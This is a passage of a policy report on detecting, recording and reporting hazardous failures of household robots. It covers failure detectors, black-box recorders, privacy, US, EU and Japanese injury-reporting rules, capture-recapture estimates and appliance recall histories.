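Training a robot to avoid rare hazards is harder. If one task in 10,000 ends in a hazardous failure, 1,200 attempts have only about an 11% chance of including one, so the robot will usually have no example to learn from. Engineers would have to stage the danger, with a doll in place of the child. A 97% success rate is also much less impressive if a glass falls on the doll in the other 3% of attempts.

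Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on people to judge outcomes, correct mistakes and reset the scene. No one does this in an ordinary home, so a maker that wants to learn from customers' robots needs software that can at least pick out the attempts worth reviewing.

### Software that detects failures

A *runtime failure detector* is a program that estimates how likely a robot's current attempt at a task is to fail. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm. The robot can then stop, ask for help or save the recording.

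*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that uses the numbers a vision-language-action model computes internally as it turns images into movement. When the model is failing, these numbers tend to fall into the same region, even for different tasks, so the detector can recognise failures in tasks it was not trained on. In simulated tasks of this kind, it gave a randomly chosen failed attempt a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

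Failures are too varied for anyone to collect examples of them all, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors only on successes and had them flag whatever looked unusual. The best detector in each test had an average *balanced accuracy* of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a detector catches and the share of successes that it doesn't flag.

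In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a newer detector that also predicts what the robot's next movements will lead to, so that it can raise an alarm before the robot carries them out. On a real robot, its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. In simulation, the first alarm came on average about 40% of the way through a failed attempt, counting a missed failure as 100%. This may be early enough to correct a badly folded towel, but other failures, such as a glass slipping, can happen without any warning.

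Different signals suit different failures, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two. One works well when a robot makes fast, jerky movements, and the other works well when the robot keeps repeating the same attempt.

The main difficulty for homes is setting the threshold for an alarm. For SAFE, ReAP and Xu's detectors, engineers use a set of successful attempts. They choose what share of these may trigger a false alarm, say 5%, and set the threshold accordingly. That rate holds only if later attempts resemble the ones they used. Every home has towels the engineers have never seen, and when Xu and colleagues gave a robot a crumpled towel or one in a new colour, some detectors flagged nearly every attempt, including successful ones. The researchers point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

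Near misses usually count as successes if the robot still finishes the chore. If engineers include these attempts when they set a failure detector's threshold, the detector will tend to treat mistakes such as dropped glasses as normal.

### Four thousand false alarms a day

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms, as with the search for burns in customer reviews. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots performs 200,000 tasks a day, and 20 of them are hazardous failures. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other tasks has a balanced accuracy of 94%, better than any of the results above. The table compares it with a detector at 80%, which is closer to current results.

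| | Balanced accuracy of 94% | Balanced accuracy of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazardous failures caught | 90% | 80% |
| Share of other tasks wrongly flagged | 2% | 20% |
| True alarms per day | 18 | 16 |
| False alarms per day | About 4,000 | About 40,000 |
| Time to review all alarms, at one minute each | 67 hours | 667 hours |
| False alarms per robot | One every two and a half days | Four a day |

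Only one in 223 of the better detector's alarms is real, but a maker could still use it. Nine full-time employees could watch all the recordings, and most owners would probably accept a robot that stopped unnecessarily every few days. With the weaker detector, the maker would need more than 80 reviewers, and owners would soon look for a way to switch the alarms off.

A slower, more thorough program could check the alarms before people review them. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 95% of the false ones, the reviewers would see about 16 hazardous failures and 200 false alarms a day. If the maker instead relied on owners, and they reported 10% of hazardous failures, it would hear of two a day.

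The example is optimistic because it leaves out alarms for harmless failures. Existing detectors look for failed tasks, whether or not the failure is dangerous. If robots also failed harmlessly at 5% of their tasks, a detector that caught 90% of those failures would raise another 9,000 alarms a day. None of these studies measured how many hazardous failures a detector catches. Detectors would probably miss most cases in which the robot completes a task but leaves something dangerous behind.

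### A black box for robots

After an accident, investigators need a record of what the robot was doing. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, to help establish why an accident happened and who was responsible.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft technical standard. The recorder only receives data, so it cannot interfere with the robot. It can store camera images, sound, touch, each motor's commanded and actual positions, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. But all of these entries are optional, as is the robot's version number. The standard has no separate entry for a remote operator taking over, although makers can define their own entries. A robot could therefore meet the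 standard without recording enough to explain an accident.

When a recorder's memory is full, new data replace the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that a flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. This works for crashes because people notice them immediately. In a home, a parent may find a glass the robot cracked a week later, after the robot has overwritten the recording. A household robot should therefore save unusual moments separately, but this again raises the problem of detecting them.

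### Investigating a staged accident

To test the idea, a team at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and its partners staged an accident in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, which used a real exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the arms, and volunteers playing warehouse workers. In the scenario, the worker wearing the exoskeleton got into a scuffle in which a colleague fell. Later, the wearer was lifting boxes alone when one hit him in the face and knocked him out. Two investigators who had seen none of this interviewed the participants and examined the exoskeleton's log.

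In the log of the second accident, every value had dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the accident happened because the exoskeleton had lost power. They could not determine whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault that day had kept the recorder from storing any data from the muscle sensors.

The zeros in the record suggested a power failure, but a broken recorder might also produce nothing but zeros. The team therefore recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. The recorder also stored only one set of values per second. A glass falls a metre in less than half a second, so the recorder could miss the fall entirely.

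The investigators found the log difficult to interpret. In hindsight, they would have examined it before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but they warned that a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

In a fictional example from the 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues, an elderly woman falls at home while reaching for a cupboard, and her care robot does not call for help. The robot's log does not record the fall, because the robot had lost its connection to the home's sensors, which it needed to detect one. The log does record the lost connection and the robot's spoken requests for help with it. The cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had probably damaged the robot's own sensors. A maker that searched its logs only for detected falls would miss this case, because the robot's malfunction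 kept the fall out of the log.

### The privacy cost

Video is often the best evidence of a near miss, but it also shows the home and what the family does there. 1X has promised that NEO's owners will schedule the sessions with remote operators. Oitzman reports that the company also promised areas the robot will never enter and the ability to blur people's faces.

Such protections have already failed with robot vacuum cleaners. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported on images that test versions of iRobot's Roomba had taken in people's homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the images to a company whose workers labelled them for AI training, and some of these workers had shared them online. The testers had agreed to let the robots collect data, but probably not to have the images shared online.

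In other cases, outsiders gained access to the robots. Australia's ABC News reported in October 2024 that hackers had taken over Ecovacs vacuum robots in several American cities and shouted racist insults through their speakers. In February 2026, The Verge reported on a man who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum robot with a game controller and found he could access thousands of other people's robots, including their cameras.

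The Roomba images leaked because people with permission to see them passed them on, so storing fewer images or blurring them would have limited the damage. This would not have helped Ecovacs or DJI customers, because the intruders had access to the robots themselves. With a humanoid, the danger would also be physical, because the connection that lets a remote operator help with the dishes could let a stranger move the robot's arms.

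### Recording less

Makers can protect privacy by sending less information, but each way of doing so removes something that engineers might need.

| Measure | What the maker still learns | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The robot analyses its video itself and sends none | Whatever its software recognised | Everything the software missed, and the chance to search old recordings with a better detector |
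| It blurs faces | How the robot and the objects moved | Whether a person was looking, frightened or in pain |
| It sends only a summary, such as "glass dropped, 14:02, version 5.3" | How often known kinds of failure occur | The cause, such as a wet glass or a weak grip, and how close the child was |
| It sends a short clip if the owner agrees | What happened in that case | Cases no one detected, and those that owners prefer to hide |

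Summaries are a good default for common failures. If robots dropped twice as many glasses after an update, the maker would know from the counts alone to restore the old version. For a hazardous failure, the maker has good reason to ask the owner for a video clip. The robot could keep the last few days of video in encrypted storage, and the owner could watch a clip before deciding whether to release it.

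An owner whose child has been hurt may not want to send the robot's maker a video of the accident, especially if it shows that nobody was watching the child. If many owners felt this way, the maker would be less likely to receive videos of serious accidents than of harmless ones. It should at least record how often owners refuse to share video for each kind of alarm.

A maker cannot learn from alarms alone which failures its detector misses. It would also have to review some recordings without alarms, and that takes a great deal of private video. In the example fleet, the better detector misses two hazardous failures a day. If employees watched a random 1% of all tasks, or 2,000 a day, they would find one of these failures every 50 days on average, after watching 100,000 household scenes. A maker could ask a few hundred well-paid volunteers for this much access, but should not demand it of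 every customer.

### The American restriction on foreign robots

Governments are also worried about what robots record. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots. The decision followed a finding by a task force convened by the White House that foreign-built robots could create cybersecurity risks, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products over national security* (2026).

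The rule covers more than humanoids. *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026), from the French robotics news site Le Fil Robotique, describes the rule as applying to connected ground robots over about 2 kg that have cameras or similar sensors and navigation software. Many vacuum robots appear to fit this description. For a robot to count as American-made, domestic parts must make up at least 65% of its component costs, a threshold due to rise to 75% in 2029. Companies can apply for exemptions.

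The same site summarises an argument from The Robot Report that the restriction will speed up a shift to smaller AI models that run on or near the robot. According to this argument, once buyers ask who can see a robot's data, the question applies wherever the robot was made, and data that never leave the building are easier to protect. Motor control already runs locally, so the shift would affect functions such as interpreting instructions and responding to unexpected events. Le Fil Robotique cautions that this is a forecast without adoption figures, and that companies already wanted local processing because it is faster and more reliable.

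The forecast is plausible for factories, where customers can negotiate over data, but the rule gives makers of home robots little reason to change. Compliance depends on where a robot and its parts come from, not on where its recordings go, so an American-made humanoid could send all its video to its maker and still comply. If the shift happens, families will gain privacy, but makers will receive fewer of the recordings they need to find and correct failures.

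### When the maker is the only reader

Suppose two companies each have 10,000 identical robots in homes, and each fleet has 20 hazardous failures a day. The careful company runs a detector, has people review the alarms, and finds 16 of the failures. The careless company relies on customer complaints and learns of two. Judged by recorded failures, the careless company's robots look eight times as safe. The careful company also has a growing file of known dangers that an injured customer's lawyer could use against it.

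A maker controls nearly everything about the record, including what the robot stores, how sensitive the detector is and when the data is deleted. If the maker raises the alarm threshold, the number of recorded failures falls even though the robots are no safer. Engineers might do this for a good reason, such as too many false alarms, but outsiders could not tell whether the reason was good. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2020 that after an accident, a family would depend entirely on the maker's goodwill to find out what went wrong.

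Airlines deal with this incentive by keeping safety investigations separate from discipline and by sharing what they learn with competitors. The 2020 framework would apply some of this to robots by putting an independent lead investigator, independent experts and one of the maker's senior engineers on the same team. Giving owners a copy of the log would also help, since they could show it to their own expert. But neither measure would reveal near misses that only the maker's software has detected. Unless the law requires every maker to keep and disclose such records, a company that searches thoroughly for failures will appear to sell more dangerous robots than its competitors do.

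## Injury registers and duties to report

To judge how safe home robots are, outsiders need evidence that makers do not control. Hospitals, parents and courts can supply some of it, and several laws require companies to disclose part of what they know.

Suppose a humanoid robot is wiping a stove in an American home. Its elbow catches the handle of a saucepan, and hot water scalds a two-year-old girl's forearm. Her father drives her to the emergency department. The robot had installed an update two nights earlier, and its AI model was in control when the accident happened, with no remote operator connected. Engineers would need both facts to learn from the accident.

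### What the hospital would record

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has counted product injuries since 1972 through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). Coders at a sample of hospitals read every emergency record and enter the cases that involve a consumer product. If a robot spilled a metal pot of hot water on someone, a coder following CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020) would enter the scald, the body part, the location and up to three products. Metal cookware has the code 0460 and hot water 1934, which leaves one place for the robot. A coder who finds no suitable code can enter 9999 until CPSC staff choose an existing code or create a new one.

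The coder also writes a comment of up to 400 characters, such as "2YOF at home, robot knocked pan of hot water off stove onto arm. DX: scald left forearm." Under the manual, coders record the brand if the hospital knows it, but they have no field for a software version or for whether a machine was acting autonomously. Those details could appear only in the comment, and only if the child's father mentioned them and a nurse wrote them down. If he says only that a pan fell on his daughter, the robot will not appear in the data.

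CPSC could add the missing fields, and it can change its codes quickly. *NEISS Reverts to Three Sex Codes after No-Gender Order* (Product Safety Letter, March 2025) reported that the agency had already removed a code to comply with a January executive order. But a field for the robot's version would not help much if most parents don't know which version their robot is running.

NEISS omits some injuries that a home robot could cause. Its manual excludes nearly all injuries at work, so it would not count a cleaner whose foot a robot crushed. The manual also excludes cuts from broken glass of unknown origin. If a robot breaks a glass at noon and a child steps on a shard that evening, the family may not know where the shard came from, in which case NEISS would not count the cut. It also omits people who treat a burn at home or see their family doctor.

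Even a complete entry shows only that a product was involved in an injury, and the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* warns that the product may not have caused it. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors were involved in an estimated 3.1 million injuries in 2024. If a robot knocked someone over and the record said only that the person fell to the floor, the injury would be counted in this category.

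### From a sample to a national total

To estimate national totals, CPSC divides hospitals into five groups and draws a sample from each. It then weights each case by the number of hospitals that the treating hospital represents. The figures below come from CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* (2025), except for the last column, which is calculated from the other two.

| Type of hospital | Hospitals in the country | Hospitals in the sample | Injuries that one case represents |
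|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8 |
| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 69 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 44 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26 |

CPSC adjusts these weights when hospitals fail to report or the number of emergency visits changes. The national estimate is the sum of all the weights:

estimated injuries = Σ<sub>h</sub> *w*<sub>h</sub> × *c*<sub>h</sub>

where *w*<sub>h</sub> is the weight of hospital *h* and *c*<sub>h</sub> its number of cases. The scalded child would add about 69 injuries to the total if her father drove to a small hospital in the sample, and 8 if he drove to a children's hospital.

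Sampling works well for common injuries. In 2023, an estimated 148,696 injuries involved general household appliances (95% confidence interval about 123,000 to 175,000), based on 3,713 sampled cases. Each case represented 40 injuries on average, so an injury of this kind had roughly a one in 40 chance of entering the sample.

A sample this small is nearly useless for rare injuries. The example fleet of 10,000 robots seriously injures about seven people a year. Even if all of them went to an emergency department and every record mentioned the robot, the chance that NEISS would contain none of them is (39/40)^7.3, or 83%. If one did appear, the estimate would probably be several times too high. CPSC regards estimates below 1,200 injuries as potentially unreliable. At one serious injury per million robot-hours, it would take more than 1.6 million robots working two hours a day to cause that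 many in a year.

CPSC can telephone families to ask for missing details, but it rarely does so for hospital cases. Of about 450,000 product cases a year, it selects about 7,000 for further investigation and completes 750 of those investigations, or 11%. For cases from other sources, such as newspaper articles, death certificates and complaints, it completes 2,950 of 4,000, or 74%. An investigator would therefore have a better chance of learning about the robot's update if the father complained to CPSC himself.

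### The replacement for NEISS

CPSC expects to replace NEISS with a system called NEISS-R by early 2027. In its July announcement, CPSC (2026) said NEISS covered about 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments, and none in 14 states. NEISS-R is to include 100 hospitals across all 50 states and increase the number of records collected each year from about 400,000 to 2 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026).

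Hospitals would send electronic health records to a contractor, KONZA Health, whose software would pick out the relevant information and pass it to CPSC. The agency would then use AI to help analyse it. Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports that the current manual method produces tens of thousands of erroneous data points a year.

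If the share of injuries in the system grew as much as the number of records, an injury's chance of appearing would rise from one in 40 to one in eight. The chance of missing every serious injury from the example fleet would fall from 83% to 38%. Even then, the software could find the robot only in records that mention it.

Foley & Lardner reports that Democratic lawmakers have asked CPSC to pause the plan over concerns about patient privacy and the agency's legal authority, and that the American Hospital Association wants the agency to collect as little data as possible. Hospitals can refuse to take part, so a dispute over privacy could leave gaps in the sample.

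### What the father and the maker could report

The father could report the accident on CPSC's website SaferProducts.gov. The site also accepts reports of a risk of injury, so a parent could use it for a near miss such as the glass on the rug. CPSC forwards an eligible report to the maker, normally within five business days, and publishes it ten business days later with any comment the maker adds. The father could mention the update in the free text and say that the robot was working alone. But he would have to know about the site and think to use it while caring for an injured child.

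If an owner reports a problem with a robot to its maker, the maker might have to tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company then has 24 hours to report, though it may first investigate for up to ten working days. CPSC depends on these reports, as Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements recalls and recent enforcement actions* notes, and it can seek penalties from companies that report late.

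No single injury automatically triggers this duty. If an injury came from the robot's learned model, though, every robot with the same software may be likely to make the same mistake. The maker could still argue that every robot occasionally misjudges a distance and that one burn does not show a defect, but that argument would be weak. The duty can also apply before anyone is hurt. If a maker's recordings showed robots repeatedly knocking pans off stoves in empty kitchens, the maker might have to report this.

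CPSC's rules treat a company as knowing what it would have learned by investigating complaints with due care, so it cannot avoid the duty to report by ignoring them. It is less clear whether this covers millions of hours of recordings that nobody has reviewed. If it does not, a maker can still reduce its legal risk by not reviewing them.

### What other parents could learn

Section 6(b) of the same Act restricts what CPSC may publish about a company. Before it releases information that would let the public identify a manufacturer, it must generally take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair, and give the company 15 days to comment. Reports under section 15(b) have stronger protection. CPSC can usually disclose them only if the company agrees, the two settle on a remedy such as a recall, the agency begins formal proceedings, or it finds that public safety requires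 disclosure.

The rule protects companies from false accusations and may make them more willing to report early, but other families may keep using the robot near their stoves while CPSC and the maker discuss what to do. At a 2017 hearing, consumer groups including Kids In Danger asked for looser limits because section 6(b) "severely restricts" warnings before a recall. Reports on SaferProducts.gov are exempt, so the father's account could reach the public sooner than the maker's more detailed one.

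### The safety commission in late 2026

CPSC has lost staff just as household humanoids are about to arrive. It had about 545 employees in 2024, according to Mondaq. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reports that the fiscal 2027 request provides for 459. CPSC's last full appropriation, for 2024, was about $151 million, compared with the $135 million now requested. The budget also proposes moving the agency's functions into the Department of Health and Human Services, which the National Consumers League (2026) opposed in a letter to the Senate.

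President Trump removed three commissioners from the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in May 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). Two new commissioners have since joined the acting chairman, Peter Feldman. Their arrival restored the quorum the agency needs for formal decisions, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

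Former employees of the CPSC fear that it is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). In October, the agency publicised its inspector general's praise for better leadership, but acknowledged that the same report still lists resource management as a challenge. For robots, the loss of staff probably matters most in investigations, because software can sort two million hospital records but a person still has to call the family and read the robot's log.

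### Accident reports and logs in the European Union

If the accident happened in Lyon, the maker's duty to report would depend more on the injury. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a manufacturer that learns of an accident caused by its product must notify the national authorities without undue delay. The duty covers deaths and serious health effects, including temporary ones. The report must identify the product and describe the circumstances as far as the maker knows them, but it does not have to include the software version. A maker might also argue that the family caused the accident by leaving the pan's handle over the edge of the stove.

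The Machinery Regulation could supply the missing technical details. It applies from 20 January 2027, and changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act do not delay it, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). Machines must be able to log safety software installed after sale and keep each entry for five years after the upload. If a safety system has "self-evolving" behaviour, the machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. In Lyon, the software log could show whether Tuesday's update had changed the safety software, and the decision data might show why the robot did not stop.

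Authorities can request these logs only to check that a machine complies with the regulation, which gives the family no right to them. The regulation also excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum is probably such an appliance, but it is debatable whether a humanoid that cleans, carries and opens the door is one. Le Fil Robotique stresses that which rules apply depends on what a robot is used for, not how it looks.

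### When the AI Act would apply

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, including serious harm to health or property, but they do not have to report near misses. They have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, or ten if somebody has died.

Whether a home robot is high-risk depends on its design. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine, or is itself the machine, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that machine before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment when self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour performs a safety function. A robot that relies on a learned model to detect children and stop therefore has a good chance of being high-risk, but one whose only safety function is a mechanical limit on force might not be, even if the same kind of model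 moves its arms. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that changes only through the maker's updates is "self-evolving".

The duty to report was originally due to apply to AI in such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. If European households begin receiving their robots in early 2027, an accident in the first months would fall before either date, so the duty would not cover it.

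### Evidence in court

The family in Lyon might get the robot's records by suing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If the family shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective, though the maker can try to rebut this.

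This gives makers a reason to keep good records, since a court may be suspicious of a company that cannot explain its robot. But a court can only order a company to hand over records that exist, so the evidence available depends heavily on what the robot's black box stores. Lawsuits also begin only after somebody has been harmed, so they don't cover near misses, such as a dropped pan that lands on an empty floor.

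### Published and pending safety standards

Standards describe how engineers can meet general legal requirements, but the ones that fit humanoids best are unfinished. The table shows the status of the standards as of September 2026.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Published |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots | In final approval |
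| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, including two-legged ones | In preparation, no date announced |
| ISO 10218, 2025 edition | Industrial robots | Published |
| UL 3300 | Service and entertainment robots | Published |

According to the guide that Le Fil Robotique summarises, none of the five ISO texts it examined on humanoid and legged mobile robots had been published, including the two pending ones above. ISO 25785-1 addresses robots that can fall over but is written for industry, which is a further problem for makers of household humanoids. Research offers limited help, because most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) concentrate on physical safety, while fewer deal with standards or cybersecurity.

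These standards can require a limit on force or a reliable emergency stop. They cannot list every way a kitchen might be arranged, so none of them could guarantee that a robot keeps its elbow away from a pan.

### Japan's accident reports and American crash reports

Japan has required reports of serious product accidents since 2007. A manufacturer or importer must report within ten days of learning of a death, an injury that needs at least 30 days of treatment, a lasting disability, carbon monoxide poisoning or a fire. If a robot vacuum catches fire on its charger, the maker must report it even if nobody is hurt. The key difference from American law is that a Japanese company must report a serious accident unless a defect clearly did not cause it, whereas an American company must report once it has information pointing to a dangerous defect.

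This suits learned behaviour well, because a maker may need months to find out why a robot moved as it did. But Japan's threshold is high, so neither a scald that heals in two weeks nor a near miss would qualify.

American rules for automated driving come closer to what home robots need. In 2021 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or sent someone to hospital.

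| | US section 15(b) | Japan's accident reports | US crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Information pointing to a dangerous defect | A serious accident, unless a defect clearly did not cause it | A sufficiently serious crash with automation on during the last 30 seconds |
| Specific fields for automation and software version | No | No | Yes |
| What the public sees | Usually nothing before a recall or other formal action | A summary, sometimes without the company's name | A table of crashes, with some details withheld |

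The 30-second rule would be useful in homes because, without it, a maker could blame a burn on human error if a remote operator had taken over one second before the robot dropped a hot pan. The crash reports filed with NHTSA also have a field for the software version, though companies can ask the agency to keep the entry confidential.

The number of crash reports does not show which company is safest. NHTSA warns that cars differ in how much data they send to their makers, so a company with better data may report more crashes. Its crash table also omits the distance each company's cars have driven. Reports on home robots would have both problems. In addition, a carmaker can detect a serious crash when an airbag deploys, but a robot has no equivalent signal when water scalds a child. A similar rule for robots would need to make each maker report how many hours its robots have run in total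 and how it searches for accidents.

### Estimating the injuries that no register contains

Under-reporting can be severe even where trained staff are present. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of the problems hospitals had with medical devices reached the federal regulator, and that serious problems were less likely to reach it than minor ones. In 2006 Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared several sets of records in Michigan and estimated that the national survey of workplace injuries missed up to 68% of cases. Neither figure applies directly to homes, but parents have less training and fewer duties to report than nurses or employers.

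Rosenman's team used *capture-recapture*, a method that biologists developed to count wild animals. It compares two incomplete lists of the same events. Suppose a city's hospitals know of 60 people whom robots injured in a year, the maker knows of 30, and 12 people are on both lists. The maker has heard of 12 of the hospitals' 60 patients, or 20%. If it has also heard of 20% of all injured people, there must be 30 / 0.2 = 150 of them. In symbols:

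*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of people on both. The two lists together contain 60 + 30 − 12 = 78 people, so 72 are on neither. The 20% is an estimate of the maker's reporting probability.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. Severe injuries break this assumption, because they are more likely both to bring someone to hospital and to prompt a complaint. Suppose 50 of the 150 injuries are severe and the rest are mild:

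| | Number of injuries | Known to hospitals | Known to the maker | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Mild | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 150 | 60 | 30 | 21 |

The lists are as long as before, but the formula now gives 60 × 30 / 21, or about 86 injuries instead of 150. Applying it to each row separately gives the correct answers, 50 and 100. Analysts should therefore separate injuries by severity, although the estimate for mild cases would be very uncertain because it rests on a single match.

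Someone also has to match patients across the two lists. This requires names or other identifying details, which critics of NEISS-R do not want a contractor to hold. A hospital or an independent body could do the matching and give CPSC and the maker only the totals.

### AI incident databases

Several databases collect reports of accidents involving AI from around the world. The best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which searches news articles automatically. Both depend heavily on the press, so they are most likely to contain home-robot cases that journalists cover, such as the leaked Roomba images and the hacked Ecovacs vacuums. The scalded child's case would probably appear only if her family spoke to a reporter.

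Like the news reports they draw on, these databases cannot provide injury rates, but anyone can read them. If the accident with the saucepan were in one, an engineer at a competing company could put a pan on a test stove, turn its handle outward and see what her own robot does.

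## Recall histories of appliances and household robots

A *recall* is an offer to repair, replace or refund a product that turns out to be dangerous after people have bought it. In fiscal 2019, American companies ran 259 voluntary recalls covering about 20 million units, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Recall histories are the longest record of companies correcting dangerous products in homes. They show how quickly a company acts once it knows of a fault, how many homes the correction reaches, and whether the correction works.

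### Gree's dehumidifiers

In July 2012, two executives of Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers from the Chinese manufacturer Gree, received a customer's video of a burning unit, according to the summary of their indictment in Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First Ever Criminal Prosecution* (2025). By September the company knew that its dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire, and that it had to tell the CPSC. It reported the fires about six months late and the defects about nine months late, and kept selling the machines for at least six months, according to the Justice Department's *Gree Subsidiary Sentenced for Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*.

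Gree first recalled its dehumidifiers in September 2013. After an expansion in January 2014, the recall covered about 2.5 million units in the United States, according to CPSC's *Gree Reannounces Dehumidifier Recall Following 450 Fires* (2016). The number of reported fires rose from 46 to 121 by May 2014, according to International Business Times' *Dehumidifier Recall 2014* (2014), and to about 450 by November 2016.

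Better reporting probably explains part of this rise. A family that had put out a small fire in 2011 may have learned only from the recall that other people's dehumidifiers had burned too. A recall makes owners more likely to report fires, so reports can increase even while the number of fires falls. A robot maker should expect a similar effect after its first recall, and should ask for the date of each failure to separate old cases from new ones.

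But many of the dehumidifiers clearly stayed in use. CPSC lists four deaths in house fires that recalled units may have caused, one in 2016 and three in 2022. The last three people died more than eight years after the first recall.

In November 2023 a jury convicted the two executives of conspiracy and failure to report. They received prison sentences of 38 and 40 months in June 2025, the first such sentences under the Consumer Product Safety Act, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Three Gree companies had already agreed to a $91 million settlement. CPSC's statement on the verdicts, *Historic Criminal Verdicts Against Executives for Failing to Report Fire Hazards*, suggests that earlier reporting might have prevented at least four deaths. That is possible, particularly if Gree sold the burned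 units during the delay. But the deaths came years after the recall, so the failure to remove dehumidifiers from homes probably mattered at least as much as the late report.

Gree was also slow to apply what it had learned to similar machines. In August 2023 it recalled another 1.56 million dehumidifiers because they too could overheat and catch fire, according to CPSC's *Gree Recalls 1.56 Million Dehumidifiers Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2023). The company had made them between 2011 and early 2014, so they were at least nine years old by then. To get a refund, owners first had to join a waitlist and could expect to hear back in six to eight weeks, according to the PR Newswire announcement (2023).

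### Whirlpool's tumble dryers and Peloton's treadmill

In November 2015, Whirlpool announced that fluff could catch fire if it touched the heating element in tumble dryers sold in Britain under names such as Hotpoint and Indesit. It offered a free repair, but many owners had to wait months for an engineer. Whirlpool told them they could keep using the dryer while they waited, as long as they did not leave it unattended. In August 2016, a dryer awaiting repair started a fire in a London tower block. In February 2017, after the consumer group Which? had gone to court over the matter, Whirlpool told owners to unplug the dryers. It began a full recall only in July 2019, under pressure from the government.

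While a maker of household robots works on a correction, it should switch off the dangerous function rather than give owners similar advice, such as to watch the robot whenever it handles hot pans. People buy such a robot so that they don't have to watch it, and the maker should assume that many will ignore the advice.

Peloton's Tread+ treadmill could pull children, pets and objects under its rear end. According to CPSC, Peloton received the first reports of this in December 2018 but did not inform the agency until March 2021. By then the company had more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death. In April 2021 CPSC warned families with small children or pets to stop using the machine. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the treadmill was safe if owners followed the instructions, which included keeping children away. Less than three weeks later it agreed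 to a recall, and its chief executive, John Foley, apologised for not cooperating sooner. CPSC fined the company $19 million in January 2023.

| | Gree dehumidifiers | Whirlpool dryers in the UK | Peloton Tread+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company knew of failures | By July 2012 | By 2015 | December 2018 |
| Company told the authorities | About March 2013 | 2015 | March 2021 |
| Recall | September 2013 | Repairs from November 2015, recall in July 2019 | May 2021 |
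| Units | About 2.5 million | About 5.3 million | About 125,000 |
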